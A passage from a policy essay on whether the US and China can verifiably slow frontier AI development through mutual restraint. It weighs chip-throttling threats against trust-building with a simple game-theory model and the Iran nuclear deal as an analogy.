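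*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Although the account does not concern AI, a threat of throttling would be at least as easy to misread.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a pacing deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) goes further and calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each country. Restraint could be rational even without threats if leaders fear an uncontrollable AI enough.

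Even when mutual restraint is in a country's interest, the country needs confidence that its rival will hold back too. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2 and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, the expected value of holding back is 4*p* and that of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). It should hold back only if *p* is above two-thirds.

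An agreed penalty that reduced the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 would lower that threshold to one-half. But if the threat of a penalty also made the country so suspicious that *p* fell from 70% to 45%, a deal that might otherwise have worked would fail. Whether force helps therefore depends on which effect is larger. A penalty that both sides have accepted should cause less suspicion than one that a rival imposes.

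Abecassis's circularity problem is harder for supporters of pressure to answer. A state must make threats to win inspections, but without inspections it doesn't know which assets to threaten. It could get around this by threatening assets not clearly linked to dangerous AI, which Abecassis calls apparently unprecedented. He also warns that states would have to examine any openness won by coercion very carefully.

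Throttling fits that description fairly well. Washington can stop the sale or rental of chips to a Chinese laboratory without knowing what the laboratory is doing, so it can apply pressure before any inspector arrives. A visible limit on chips or data centers also makes the problem less circular, because satellites and sales records can provide the first evidence. But throttling restricts harmless projects along with dangerous ones, which makes it look more like containment.

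Relying on trust is also circular, because each side wants to trust the other before admitting inspectors but wants inspections before it trusts the other. Small voluntary steps could help. American companies have begun admitting embedded evaluators, and if Chinese companies did the same, both governments would gain some experience of inspection before they had to rely on it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) similarly combines methods that one country can use alone with methods that need both countries. However, voluntary steps can't constrain a government that refuses to take them.

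Iran's nuclear program offers some support for each side. The public learned of the Natanz plant in 2002, before inspectors had seen it. Foreign governments later restricted Iran's banking and oil sales, and in 2015 Iran accepted close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The sanctions worked without being precisely targeted, as throttling might. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran then enriched far more uranium than the deal had allowed.

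Pressure can bring a country to accept inspection, but the agreement is unlikely to last unless the pressure ends when the country complies. A throttling threat would have a better chance if Washington published the limit it wanted, accepted the same limit for American companies and listed the restrictions it would drop or forgo in return. None of the announcements from September or November contains such an offer.
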